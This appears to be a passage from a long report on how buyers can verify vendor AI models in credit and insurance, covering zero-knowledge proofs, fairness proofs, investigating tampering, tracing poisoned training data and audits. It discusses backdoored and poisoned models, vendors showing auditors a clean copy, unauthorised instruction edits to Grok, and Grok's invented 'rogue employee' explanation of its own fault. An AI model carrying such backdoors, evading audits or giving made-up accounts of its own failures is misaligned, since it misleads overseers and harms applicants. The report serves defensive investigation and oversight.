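If *θ* stands for the weights of version 7 and *r* for the random number, the vendor publishes the commitment *C* before the service starts. The validators, who have seen the weights, confirm that *C* belongs to the version they tested. When the lender sends the applicant's data *x*, the vendor returns 12% with a proof that it knows some *θ* and *r* for which

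Com(*θ*, *r*) = *C* and *f*(*θ*, *x*) = 0.12

where Com is the function that calculates the commitment and *f* is the model's calculation. The lender's software checks the proof using only *C*, *x* and the score. If the vendor had used version 8 and got a different score, it couldn't have produced a valid proof.

It may seem odd that the lender can check a calculation on numbers it can't see. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the method behind many of these systems, the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the vendor has committed to the secret numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, and claims that they add up to 14. It writes them as the values of

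*h*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* + 2*b*

when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. Adding the values for *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 leaves 8 − 2*a*, which the vendor sends to the lender. The lender puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 6, and confirms that they make 14. It then picks a random value for *a*, say 10, for which the expression equals −12.

Now the vendor sends *h*(10, *b*), which is 2*b* − 7. The lender puts in 0 and 1 again, gets −7 and −5, and confirms that they add up to −12. Finally, the lender picks a random *b*, say 4, and asks the vendor to show from the commitment that *h*(10, 4) is 1.

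If the vendor had claimed a total of 15, it would have needed a false first line, such as 8 − *a*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random point the false line almost certainly has the wrong value. At 10, it gives −2 instead of −12. The vendor would have to back up that wrong value in the next round, and the final check against the commitment would expose it.

Real systems choose the random points from a very large range and add random masks so that the messages don't reveal the secrets. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. A credit model is a long series of additions and multiplications, and the vendor's software can prove in a similar way that it did them correctly. The vendor can also derive the random points from a hash and send the whole proof at once instead of over several rounds.

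The lender still has to trust the mathematics, the software that implements it, and the validators who matched the commitment. The proof also doesn't stop the lender from using exact scores to copy a simple scorecard. Sanjaya and colleagues assume that the client knows the model's structure but not its weights.

Language models choose their words at random, so a vendor could run the right model on a claim ten times and return the answer it liked best, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the two sides have to agree on the random numbers in advance. Hardware attestation would have the same weakness if the vendor could submit a claim as often as it liked.

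### What the proofs cost

Uddin and colleagues tested proofs on a logistic regression with four variables (income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value), using real US mortgage applications from 2022. Because each proof covered 1,024 applications and the number of approvals in each racial group, the figures below don't give the resources needed to prove one score. They do show that proofs for a small scorecard are practical.

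| What the software proved | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-variable scorecard, group totals for 1,024 applications | About 4 seconds | About 0.04 seconds | 774 KB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens, older method (zkGPT) | 147.7 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 109 KB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens, zkComposer | 30.6 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 269 KB |
| Llama 2 7B (zkLLM) | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds | 183 KB |

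The measurements come from different machines, so small differences between the rows mean little. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 0.095 seconds to run, so the older method made the whole process about 1,600 times slower. Sanjaya and colleagues reduced the slowdown to about 320 times by splitting the model into 12 parts, proving the parts at the same time, and linking them with commitments to the numbers passed from one part to the next.

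Even the faster method used 192 processor cores and 211 GB of memory for a text of roughly 50 words. With the older method, memory use more than doubled, from 240.5 GB to 532.4 GB, when the text grew from 64 tokens to 256. A medical report can be many thousands of tokens long.

The Llama figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). At 388 seconds each, proofs for an insurer's 10,000 claims would take one machine about 45 days. The same paper proposes a much lighter check. The vendor commits to all the numbers the model calculates to reach its answer, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the ones along a path through the model. The client verifies them in about 12 milliseconds.

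The lighter proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and it reveals the weights along the path, which a vendor may not accept. It presumably gives less certainty than a full proof because it covers only part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps full proofs but makes one for each layer of a language model, so many machines can share the work. Its verifier also checks the commitment to the weights against the model the provider announced.

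None of this is close to a product for large language models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs, and it rated the method as still needing research and development.

For a scorecard, missing software features are probably a bigger obstacle to the method than speed. The vendor could return the score at once and send the proof a few minutes later. Uddin and colleagues built their proof with existing software called EZKL, but it could not handle their gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of credit model made of many decision trees.

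Their system did tell versions apart. They trained the model twice on different parts of the data, and a proof from the first version failed when they checked it as if it came from the second. But the system had no separate commitment to the weights, so an examiner could confirm that a proof matched the verification key she held but could not independently confirm that the key belonged to the weights the bank had shown her. A lender in the same position would need the validators to vouch for the key. The lender may find it simpler to have an independent company keep a copy of the model and rescore some of its applicants.

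### Proofs that a model is fair

A vendor can also prove something about the model as a whole, such as that it treats two groups of applicants similarly, while keeping the weights secret. A common measure is the demographic parity gap,

|P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|

which is 0.06 if the model approves 70% of one group and 64% of the other.

Uddin and colleagues proved this gap for white and nonwhite mortgage applicants. Their 32 proofs covered 32,768 applications and gave a gap of 0.062, close to the 0.065 in the full test set of 102,477. An earlier attempt with 1,024 applications had given 0.146 when the full set's figure was 0.091. They attribute that difference to chance in a small sample, which a proof does not reduce.

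Whoever chooses which applications a proof covers can pick ones that make the results look good. In Uddin and colleagues' design, a random value from the examiner determines the selection, but their experiment used a fixed value. They acknowledge that a bank could still remove awkward applications from the pool before the draw, unless it had already committed to the whole pool.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of fairness by giving each applicant a personal certificate. The certificate contains a distance *ε*, and the model makes the same decision for everyone whose other details are within *ε* of the applicant's, whatever their race or sex. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 KB. The researchers' software leaves out the commitment to the weights, which would show that every customer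 gets the same model.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate a limit on the gap in a model's results between groups. They use the model's weights and a few summary figures, such as the difference in the groups' average incomes, without running the model on applicants. This let them prove fairness for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Showing that the vendor used that network for a particular applicant requires a further proof.

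*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes the system closest to a buyer's needs, because it checks the decisions customers actually received. First the provider commits to a model and proves that its gap is small on test data. Then, for every request, the customer and the provider exchange signed copies of the data and the answer, and the customer sends an auditor a hash of both. This took about a quarter of a second.

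Later the provider proves that the gap was also small across all the recorded answers. For a random sample of them, it proves that the committed model gave the answer and that nobody has altered the record. If cheating changes the gap by *ε* and the auditor samples *n* answers from each group, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*/2)ⁿ

With 3,800 answers from each group, a provider that shifts the gap by 0.01 has about 5 chances in a billion of escaping detection. For a shift of 0.0005, that chance could be as high as 39%. For a logistic regression, checking the 7,600 answers took about 83 minutes on a laptop. The design assumes that the customer, the provider and the auditor don't collude, and that customers give true information.

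Lenders would have trouble using OATH as it stands. It makes a model fair by giving each group its own cut-off, and a US lender that set a different cut-off for each race would almost certainly break the law. It also requires each applicant's group, which US lenders generally may not ask for except on mortgage applications.

These proofs cover only the measure their designers chose. A model with a small gap in approval rates between two groups can still be much less accurate for one of them, or refuse almost everyone in both. FairProof could even issue an excellent certificate to an applicant whose score is wrong because of a coding error, as long as the model would have made the same mistake about a similar applicant of another race.

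### A true record of a bad model

Suppose the backdoor that favours the repair firm was already in the claims model when the validators approved it. The vendor signs the file, lists its packages and logs the release, and every server passes attestation. The vendor can produce a valid proof for each of the 400 false approvals, because the approved model did approve those claims. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says signing is meant to detect tampering after training, whereas poisoned data alters the model during training.

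The proofs would be much more useful if somebody substituted an altered model later, just for those 400 claims. The vendor could not prove a false approval, so the software would reject it automatically and nobody would have to recognise the claim as false. The insurer would still have to ask for proofs of about as many randomly chosen decisions as it would need to review by hand.

An honest mistake can pass through the same way. Uddin and colleagues had one mortgage application in their data whose loan-to-value figure was nearly 3,000 standard deviations from the average, probably because of a leftover placeholder code. They found it only because one batch kept failing to finish. Extreme values had also distorted the model, and after the researchers capped them, the approval gap in the full test set fell from 0.091 to 0.065. If the code had been a more ordinary number, the proofs would probably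 have gone through and the model would have stayed wrong.

Wrong input can also go undetected. During the Equifax error, a lender that calculated its own scores from Equifax's faulty attributes could have had a valid proof for every score. Attestation wouldn't reveal a processor fault, because the right software would still be running, but a zero-knowledge proof would normally fail if the score didn't follow from the committed weights and the applicant's data.

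## Telling error from tampering

Few vendors offer such proofs, so a buyer that finds a wrong decision usually has to work out the cause from records and tests. Suppose the insurer's staff notice that the claims model approved several inflated bills from one repair firm. The cause could be a bug, forged invoices, a switch to a cheaper model or a backdoor, and the approvals would look the same in each case. The insurer should save the evidence before anyone attempts a fix, which can erase traces of the cause.

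### The order of the investigation

The insurer first copies its own logs, the claims exactly as it sent them, and the answers and version numbers it received to storage that nobody involved can edit. It also asks the vendor in writing to keep its logs, settings and model files. Even a day's delay can mean losing evidence. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding remarks about South African politics to unrelated replies. Somebody deleted many of those replies within hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

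The buyer's own records may be more useful than the vendor's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's privacy controls limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, which made it harder to investigate complaints about Claude. Customers can read their own records without those limits. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. She found that the model had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic later traced a decline in the tool's quality to three changes. The symptoms closely matched her report, although Anthropic did not confirm all her claims.

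Next, the insurer needs to know when the answers changed. It can compare stored scores for similar claims, or the results of its reference cases, and then check the date against every release by the vendor, its data suppliers and its own engineers. Complaints may not show when a fault began, so an investigator who relies on them can miss the original error. One of the faults in Claude began on August 5, 2025, but complaints spiked on August 29, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones.

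If the vendor has kept its old versions, it can use binary search to find the release that introduced a fault. With 64 releases, for example, it runs an affected claim on the middle one, then on the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and repeats this until it has found the release, which takes six tests. This works only if the fault appears every time and has a single cause.

The insurer then asks the vendor to compare the running service with the version the validators approved. The comparison should cover the settings, software packages and standing instructions as well as the hash of the weights. These should all be taken from the live server, because documentation, even a signed log, can omit a change that nobody recorded. In July 2025, xAI blamed a fault in Grok partly on a line in its instructions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the line was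 missing from the history of instructions that xAI had published and updated by hand.

After that, an outside specialist can replay the affected claims on a clean copy of the approved model, using the data as it was on the day. The results narrow the search:

- If the clean copy also approves the inflated bills, the invoices may be forged, or the model may have had the fault when the validators approved it.
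- If the clean copy refuses them, the specialist runs the weights file from the live server on a separate machine. If that file approves the bills, the weights have changed.
- If both files refuse them, the cause is more likely to be in the vendor's settings, instructions or servers, or in the connection to the insurer.

One replay isn't enough to rule out an intermittent fault, and even many replays may miss it if the test machine doesn't behave like the live one.

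To see who was affected and who gained, the insurer also groups the wrong decisions by repair firm, adjuster, region, server and date, and compares them with the correct ones. Equifax's error raised and lowered scores for all sorts of people, as an accident usually would. Tampering normally benefits someone, who may be the vendor itself or a rival of a firm whose claims the model keeps refusing.

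By this stage, the insurer should know roughly when and where the change happened, so the vendor can search a few hours of access records instead of a year's. The vendor checks who opened the file or changed the setting, whether the change was approved, what reason was given, and whether there is any link to the beneficiary. A name in the log identifies an account, but somebody else may have used the password.

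Most suspicious findings also have an innocent explanation:

| Observation | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The live file's hash differs from the approved one | Somebody replaced the model | The vendor released an approved update and forgot to announce it |
| The hash matches, but replayed claims get different answers | Somebody changed a setting or an instruction | A server fault, or incomplete data on the day |
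| One firm gains from most of the errors | A planted rule or backdoor | The model misreads that firm's invoice format |
| Errors occur only when certain words appear | A backdoor | A natural backdoor, learnt by accident in training |
| Logs are missing for the crucial hours | Somebody deleted them | The crash that caused the fault also stopped the logging |
| A change has no recorded approval | An insider or a stolen password | An engineer made an emergency repair |
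| The errors stop when the insurer asks questions | Somebody removed the change | A routine restart cleared the fault |

### Weighing the clues

An investigator can combine clues like these with a rule from probability theory. She starts with the odds of tampering before looking at the clues, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which measures how much more often the clue appears with tampering than without it. If *T* stands for tampering, *N* for any other cause, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ for two clues, the new odds are

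odds(*T*) × [P(*E*₁ | *T*) / P(*E*₁ | *N*)] × [P(*E*₂ | *T*) / P(*E*₂ | *N*)]

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose that one in 200 suspicious faults in claims models comes from tampering, so the starting odds are 1 to 199. One firm gains from most of the errors in 80% of tampering cases but only 4% of the others, a ratio of 20. Logs are missing in 50% of tampering cases and 5% of the others, a ratio of 10. The repair-firm case has both clues, so the odds become

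(1 / 199) × 20 × 10 = 200 / 199

or about even. Two striking clues have raised the probability of tampering from 0.5% to 50%, which justifies a serious investigation but not an accusation.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that among cases with the same kind of cause, logs are equally likely to be missing whether or not one firm gains. But the vendor might process the repair firm's unusual invoices on a separate server. If that server crashed and restarted with old settings, it could misread the firm's bills and lose its logs, so a single accident would produce both clues.

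Suppose that accidents like this are common enough for logs to be missing in 40% of the innocent cases where one firm gains, instead of 5%. The second ratio should then be 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25, and the odds fall to 25 to 199, a probability of about 11%. The difference is easier to see in 20,000 imaginary faults:

| | Tampering | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| All suspicious faults | 100 | 19,900 |
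| One firm gains | 80 | 796 |
| One firm gains and logs are missing, if the clues are independent | 40 | About 40 |
| One firm gains and logs are missing, if one accident can cause both | 40 | About 318 |

How the insurer found the firm also matters. If it searched the records of 500 repair firms for one that had done unusually well, and each firm had a 1% chance of doing that well by luck, the chance of finding at least one would be more than 99%. The ratio of 20 is reasonable only if something else, such as a tip, had already led the insurer to suspect this firm.

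The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how often tampering causes such faults. The same two independent clues would give a probability of tampering of about 9% with starting odds of 1 to 1,999, and about 80% with starting odds of 1 to 49. An investigator should try several starting odds and report the range of resulting probabilities.

She will often learn more from a test that can distinguish between the explanations than from another ambiguous clue. Here, the vendor could send the firm's claims through a different server. If the model still approves the inflated bills, the crash is much less likely to be the cause.

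### Three real cases

First-hand accounts of investigations exist for three general language models, but no vendor of credit or claims models seems to have published a comparable one. The first account concerns Claude, whose customers complained in August 2025 that its answers had got worse. They might reasonably have suspected that Anthropic was saving money by using a cheaper model. Anthropic blamed three bugs and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

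The August 5 bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. On August 25, a faulty setting made the models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

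The third bug shows why a replay can fail. When choosing each token, Anthropic's chips did some of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit numbers. The token ranked most likely could therefore differ between steps, and it sometimes disappeared. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

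The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An investigator who reran the prompt behind a bad answer with those tools on might have seen a good answer and wrongly concluded that the service was working properly.

The evidence favours error over tampering. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, their start dates matched recorded releases, and putting Thai characters in English answers had no obvious benefit to anyone. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and a customer could not have ruled out on their own that the model had been substituted. Misrouted requests affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's service, so a customer who compared it with Anthropic's own service might well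 have concluded that Anthropic was serving a worse model there. The compiler fault is easier to check independently, because Anthropic gave the compiler's developers an example that reproduces it.

Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 resulted from both deliberate changes and a bug. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 to make it faster, and told users so in the product. On March 26, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

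The engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because an unrelated change hid it in most of their own sessions. They found the harmful instruction by removing lines one at a time and repeating a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Detecting such a small drop takes many test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, an insurer that tested each version on a separate random sample would need nearly 3,000 claims per version.

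In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Grok's vendor, xAI, said that someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, bypassing the company's review process to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's replies support this account, because it made coherent remarks on one political subject in answer to unrelated questions, which a random fault would be unlikely to produce.

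If the statement is accurate, this was tampering by the definition used here. The motive is unknown, since xAI did not say who made the change, exactly what it was or how it got past the review. VentureBeat also quotes a Grok reply blaming a "rogue employee". An investigator should give that reply no weight, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation of its own fault without any record of who edited its instructions.

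Three months earlier, someone had added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. This change was also unauthorised, but the explanation suggests poor judgement more than malice. The access records for the February and May changes might look much the same.

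When Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI had now reported two unauthorised changes and one technical failure within about five months. After February, an investigator would have had good reason to put the starting odds of an unauthorised change at xAI well above 1 to 199, but in July that suspicion would apparently have been wrong.

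The third case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose weights are published by its Chinese developer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the security company gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of its instructions. The versions differed in irrelevant details, such as whom the code was for. Without these details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities.

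The researchers sent each prompt five times, so the Tibet figure is 68 of 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce three or four gaps this large among 120 comparisons. The wider pattern is more convincing because the details that significantly raised the rate included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all politically sensitive topics in China. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 answers.

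CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so the cause must be in the weights rather than in a filter in DeepSeek's app or API. That doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended the result. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess the reason, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training for political compliance might have taught the model to associate these names with something negative, which then affected its code.

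Deliberate sabotage and an accidental side effect would both make the code worse in response to the same words, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 and the finding hardly changes the odds of tampering. The low success rate doesn't settle the question either, because an accident could easily have a weak effect and a careful saboteur might choose one to avoid attention. The evidence needed to distinguish the two is in the training data and in DeepSeek's records of how it chose that data.

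### Tracing a wrong answer to the training data

Investigators with access to the training data can try to find the examples that caused a wrong answer. This is hard because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) groups the training examples by how they affect the model's weights, then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group without retraining it from scratch. If the wrong answer remains, the group was probably harmless and the software rules it out. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the suspected poison is left.

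In tests on image classifiers and malware detectors, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples (recall). An older technique, which estimates each example's influence separately, scored below 69% on both measures in one test.

At 98.4% precision, if the method flagged 400 claims in the insurer's training data, about six would be false accusations. Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator has the model, the training program and all the training data, which normally requires the vendor's cooperation.

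Other researchers have developed methods for language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, give each example a signature *h* with two parts. One is the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The other is the gradient at the start of the answer, which indicates how those activations would have to change to make the answer more likely. The score for a training example is the similarity between its signature and that of the wrong answer:

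*h*(training example) · *h*(wrong answer) / (|*h*(training example)| |*h*(wrong answer)|)

A score near 1 means the model processed the two in much the same way. The researchers planted backdoors in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, the ten highest-scoring examples were all poisoned, compared with at most 24% of the top ten under the best older method. The method might work less well on a claims model that answers only "approve" or "refuse", because thousands of clean examples would begin with the same word.

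CodeTracer, described in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), traces unsafe code completions to poisoned training files without needing the model's gradients. A separate language model writes a structured description of the unsafe code, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the same language model judges whether each one contains the unsafe behaviour. In the main tests, which usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, whereas the 2022 method missed between 17% and 89%. Tracing one bad completion cost $0.33.

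In one of the tests, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. That is only 0.05% of the clean files, but about two-thirds of the files it flagged. The vendor could remove all the flagged files with little loss, and in the tests this cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less. But it would be a serious mistake to accuse everyone who had supplied one.

CodeTracer also assumes that an attack caused the fault and that the person reporting it is honest. A rival of the repair firm could report a made-up wrong approval, hoping the tool would identify the firm's genuine claims as the cause. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports before the tool uses them.

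Tracing is also harder with fraud and default records, which are unbalanced because most payments are honest and most borrowers repay. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that two earlier tracing methods, including the one from 2022, did worse on unbalanced data. Sometimes the bad text is in documents a claims model looks up before it answers, such as policy manuals or repair guides, rather than in its training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a tool that finds poisoned texts in such a collection.

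Finding the examples does not establish intent. If the vendor recorded the source of each label, it might find that one contractor supplied 300 of 400 suspect labels, when about 20 would be expected from his usual 5% share of the work. That is strong evidence that the fault began with him, but he may have misunderstood the instructions. An investigator would therefore also check his other labels and any payments from the repair firm.

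### Decisions while the cause is unknown

New claims keep arriving during the investigation. False approvals of the repair firm's claims cost the insurer about $2,740 a day, whether a bug or a backdoor causes them. The firm submits between five and six claims a day, so if a manual review costs $50, reviewing them all costs about $275 a day. If reviewers can reliably recognise false claims, the review is worthwhile when there is more than about a 10% chance that the model is approving them. The insurer can start before it knows the cause, and can include the firm's claims in a larger review to give anyone involved in a scheme less warning.

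If the buyer can't tell which decisions are wrong, or if the errors could do serious harm, such as ending payment for a patient's care, it should suspend the model completely. But suspension causes delays. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day and has staff to review 300 would fall behind by 700 a day, and it must still answer each complete application within 30 days.

Going back to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic reversed the change that had triggered the compiler bug, even though its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. A lender that goes back from version 8 to version 7 must also restore the cut-off it used with version 7. If it suspects poisoned training data, it should check when the bad examples were added, because version 7 may contain the same backdoor.

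A second model, such as the lender's old scorecard, can take over some decisions or pick out cases for review. It shouldn't use the same suspect data. If it agrees with the vendor's model, that is only limited reassurance, because different models often make the same mistakes. Staff who review cases by hand should decide before they see the suspect score, so that it doesn't influence them.

The buyer also has to reconsider past decisions. The review should cover the period from the earliest plausible date of the fault until the repair reached the service the buyer uses. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, marked the 2025 incident as resolved on September 17, but the fix for misrouted requests wasn't fully rolled out to Amazon's service until September 18. A buyer that used Claude through Amazon and relied on the notice would have ended the review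 period a day too early.

A lender would normally start with refused applicants near the cut-off. It should reassess them using the data from the original application date and a model or reviewer it trusts, then contact anyone whose result changes, without waiting for a complaint. For loans it should not have made, it can usually only revise its expected losses. The insurer may be able to recover money from the repair firm, but it needs evidence for each bill, since four in five of the firm's claims were unaffected by the scheme. The vendor should keep the wrong decisions out of its training data, or the next version may learn to repeat them.

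Some duties to notify apply whatever the cause. A lender that gave an applicant the wrong reasons for a refusal has to correct them, whether a bug or an intruder caused the mistake. US bank supervisors also require banks to report computer failures that are serious enough, including accidental ones.

Other duties depend on the cause. US banks file suspicious activity reports about suspected crimes, so a bank could have to file one if an engineer was bribed, but not for a coding error. Data-breach laws generally apply when someone has obtained personal data without permission, which an intruder may have done while altering a model. A cyber-insurance policy may cover an attack but not a bug, and may set a short deadline for reporting the attack. The buyer should involve its lawyers as soon as tampering is a realistic possibility, because some of these deadlines can start before the investigation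 is finished.

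## Audits and supervision of vendor models

An insurer that has been through such an investigation will want someone to check its vendor regularly. It could hire an auditor or rely on one the vendor has hired. It might also hope that a supervisor, the public authority that oversees banks or insurers, will examine the vendor. How much they can find depends on what the vendor must show them.

### What an auditor can establish

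An auditor with black-box access to the claims model that favours one repair firm can send it claims and count the errors, but she will miss a backdoor unless she happens to send its trigger.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes further weaknesses of audits in which the auditor sees only the final answer. She can't examine the parts of a system separately, so if the vendor's service combines a model, a filter and a list of rules, she can't tell which of them approved the repair firm's claim. Explanations based on the answers alone can mislead her, and her findings give the vendor little help in fixing the fault.

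They argue for white-box access and for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. In the repair-firm case, each kind of access would answer a different question:

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model wrongly approved certain bills | Why it approved them, and whether it favours the firm in other ways |
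| White-box | Something in the weights raises the firm's chances | Who put it there, and whether the live service uses those weights |
| Outside-the-box | One contractor supplied the false labels, and nobody checked them | Whether the records are complete, and whether the firm paid him |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It recommends black-box access as the minimum for every audit, because it protects trade secrets and personal data, costs little and is easy to standardise. Cen and Alur decide whether an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which she states a claim and asks what evidence would refute it. She can use queries to test the claim that a lender's model approves two groups at the same rate, but she probably needs the data and code to test the claim that nobody trained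 the model on a forbidden variable.

The two papers agree that querying a model is not enough to answer some questions, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Whether someone tampered with the model is one of those questions, because the answer depends on who changed it and whether they had permission.

Vendors object that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest inspecting models on the vendor's own machines or in secure rooms, and giving auditors legal duties like those of financial auditors. A harder objection to answer is that white-box methods are immature. Microsoft's scanner missed some of the backdoors its developers had planted, and some backdoors are provably undetectable in practice. Still, an imperfect scan has some chance of finding the repair firm's backdoor.

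Even full access doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong model. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. A vendor could similarly keep a clean copy of its model to show auditors. The auditor should therefore take the model file from the live server on a day the vendor doesn't choose. Surprise visits help only if there are enough of them. If someone runs an altered model on 20 random days a year, one visit has about a 5% chance of catching it in use, and four visits have about a 20% chance.

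### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Most buyers never commission an audit like this. Instead, they ask the vendor for a standard report or certificate. The two they are most likely to receive both cover how the vendor runs its business.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only the security category is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

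To test a control on model releases, the accountants might pick 25 releases and check that a second person approved each one. If an engineer replaced the model without recording a release, the change would not be on the list the accountants picked from. They would find it only if they compared the list with the server's records.

Processing integrity is the category closest to a lender's concern because it covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. But a service can process data exactly as its owner promised and still predict defaults wrongly. If version 7 estimates the invented applicant's risk at 12% when it is really 8%, a service that returns 12% has still processed the data correctly.

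A buyer should also check what the report leaves out. The vendor may have excluded its cloud host or the company whose language model it uses. The report's conclusions may depend on the buyer running some controls itself, such as removing former employees' accounts.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and handling of suppliers. A certification body audits the organisation, normally returns every year and renews the certificate every three years. The certificate covers only a stated scope, so a vendor's certificate could cover its chatbot business but not its claims model.

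Neither document validates a particular score or shows the lender whether version 7 produced it. They can still make tampering less likely, because an accountant who tests access controls has a good chance of noticing if all the engineers share one administrator password.

### Four questions to ask of each regime

Supervisors can sometimes make demands that a vendor would refuse from a customer. Their powers vary widely, so a buyer should ask who is accountable for the model, who may see it, whether anyone must report changes, and whether the authorities can sanction the vendor.

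| Regime | Who is answerable? | Who may see the model? | Must anyone report changes? | Can the authorities sanction the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance for banks | The bank | The bank, as far as the vendor allows; federal examiners under a separate law | No | Not under the guidance |
| Draft US framework for insurers' vendors | The insurer, while the vendor attests to its own compliance | State insurance regulators, on request | Registered vendors would report material changes | Regulators could stop insurers from using the model |
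| EU AI Act | The vendor and the buyer, each for its own duties | National authorities | Serious incidents, but not every update | Yes, with fines |
| EU rules on critical technology suppliers | The financial firm, plus suppliers the authorities designate | European supervisors, at designated suppliers | Financial firms report major incidents | Yes, if it is a designated supplier |
| UK rules on critical suppliers | The financial firm, plus suppliers the Treasury designates | UK regulators, at designated suppliers | Designated suppliers report serious incidents | Yes, if it is a designated supplier |
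| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The bank or insurer | The institution, as far as the vendor allows | No general duty on vendors | Not under the guideline |

These answers provide little evidence about whether a regime would catch someone altering a model. Most of the rules address poor governance, such as missing documents or unclear responsibilities, and an altered model can still have excellent documents.

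### US banks: the April 2026 guidance

In April 2026, federal bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC, which oversees national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

The guidance applies the same principles to vendor models, even though a bank may never receive their code, data or methods. Sound practice is to understand a model's design, development data and performance, have the bank's own staff or an outside party validate it, and keep monitoring it. If a bank has a model customised, it should document and justify the adjustments. Where a bank can't easily evaluate a model's theory, the guidance suggests comparing the model with others or using measures that help explain its results.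 The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendor models as streamlined compared with those of 2011.

A bank could do all of this and still not know that version 8 had replaced version 7, because the guidance does not mention change notices, version numbers or vendors' logs. It does not discuss deliberate alteration either. Monitoring might reveal a large shift in scores, whatever its cause, but would probably miss a small scheme.

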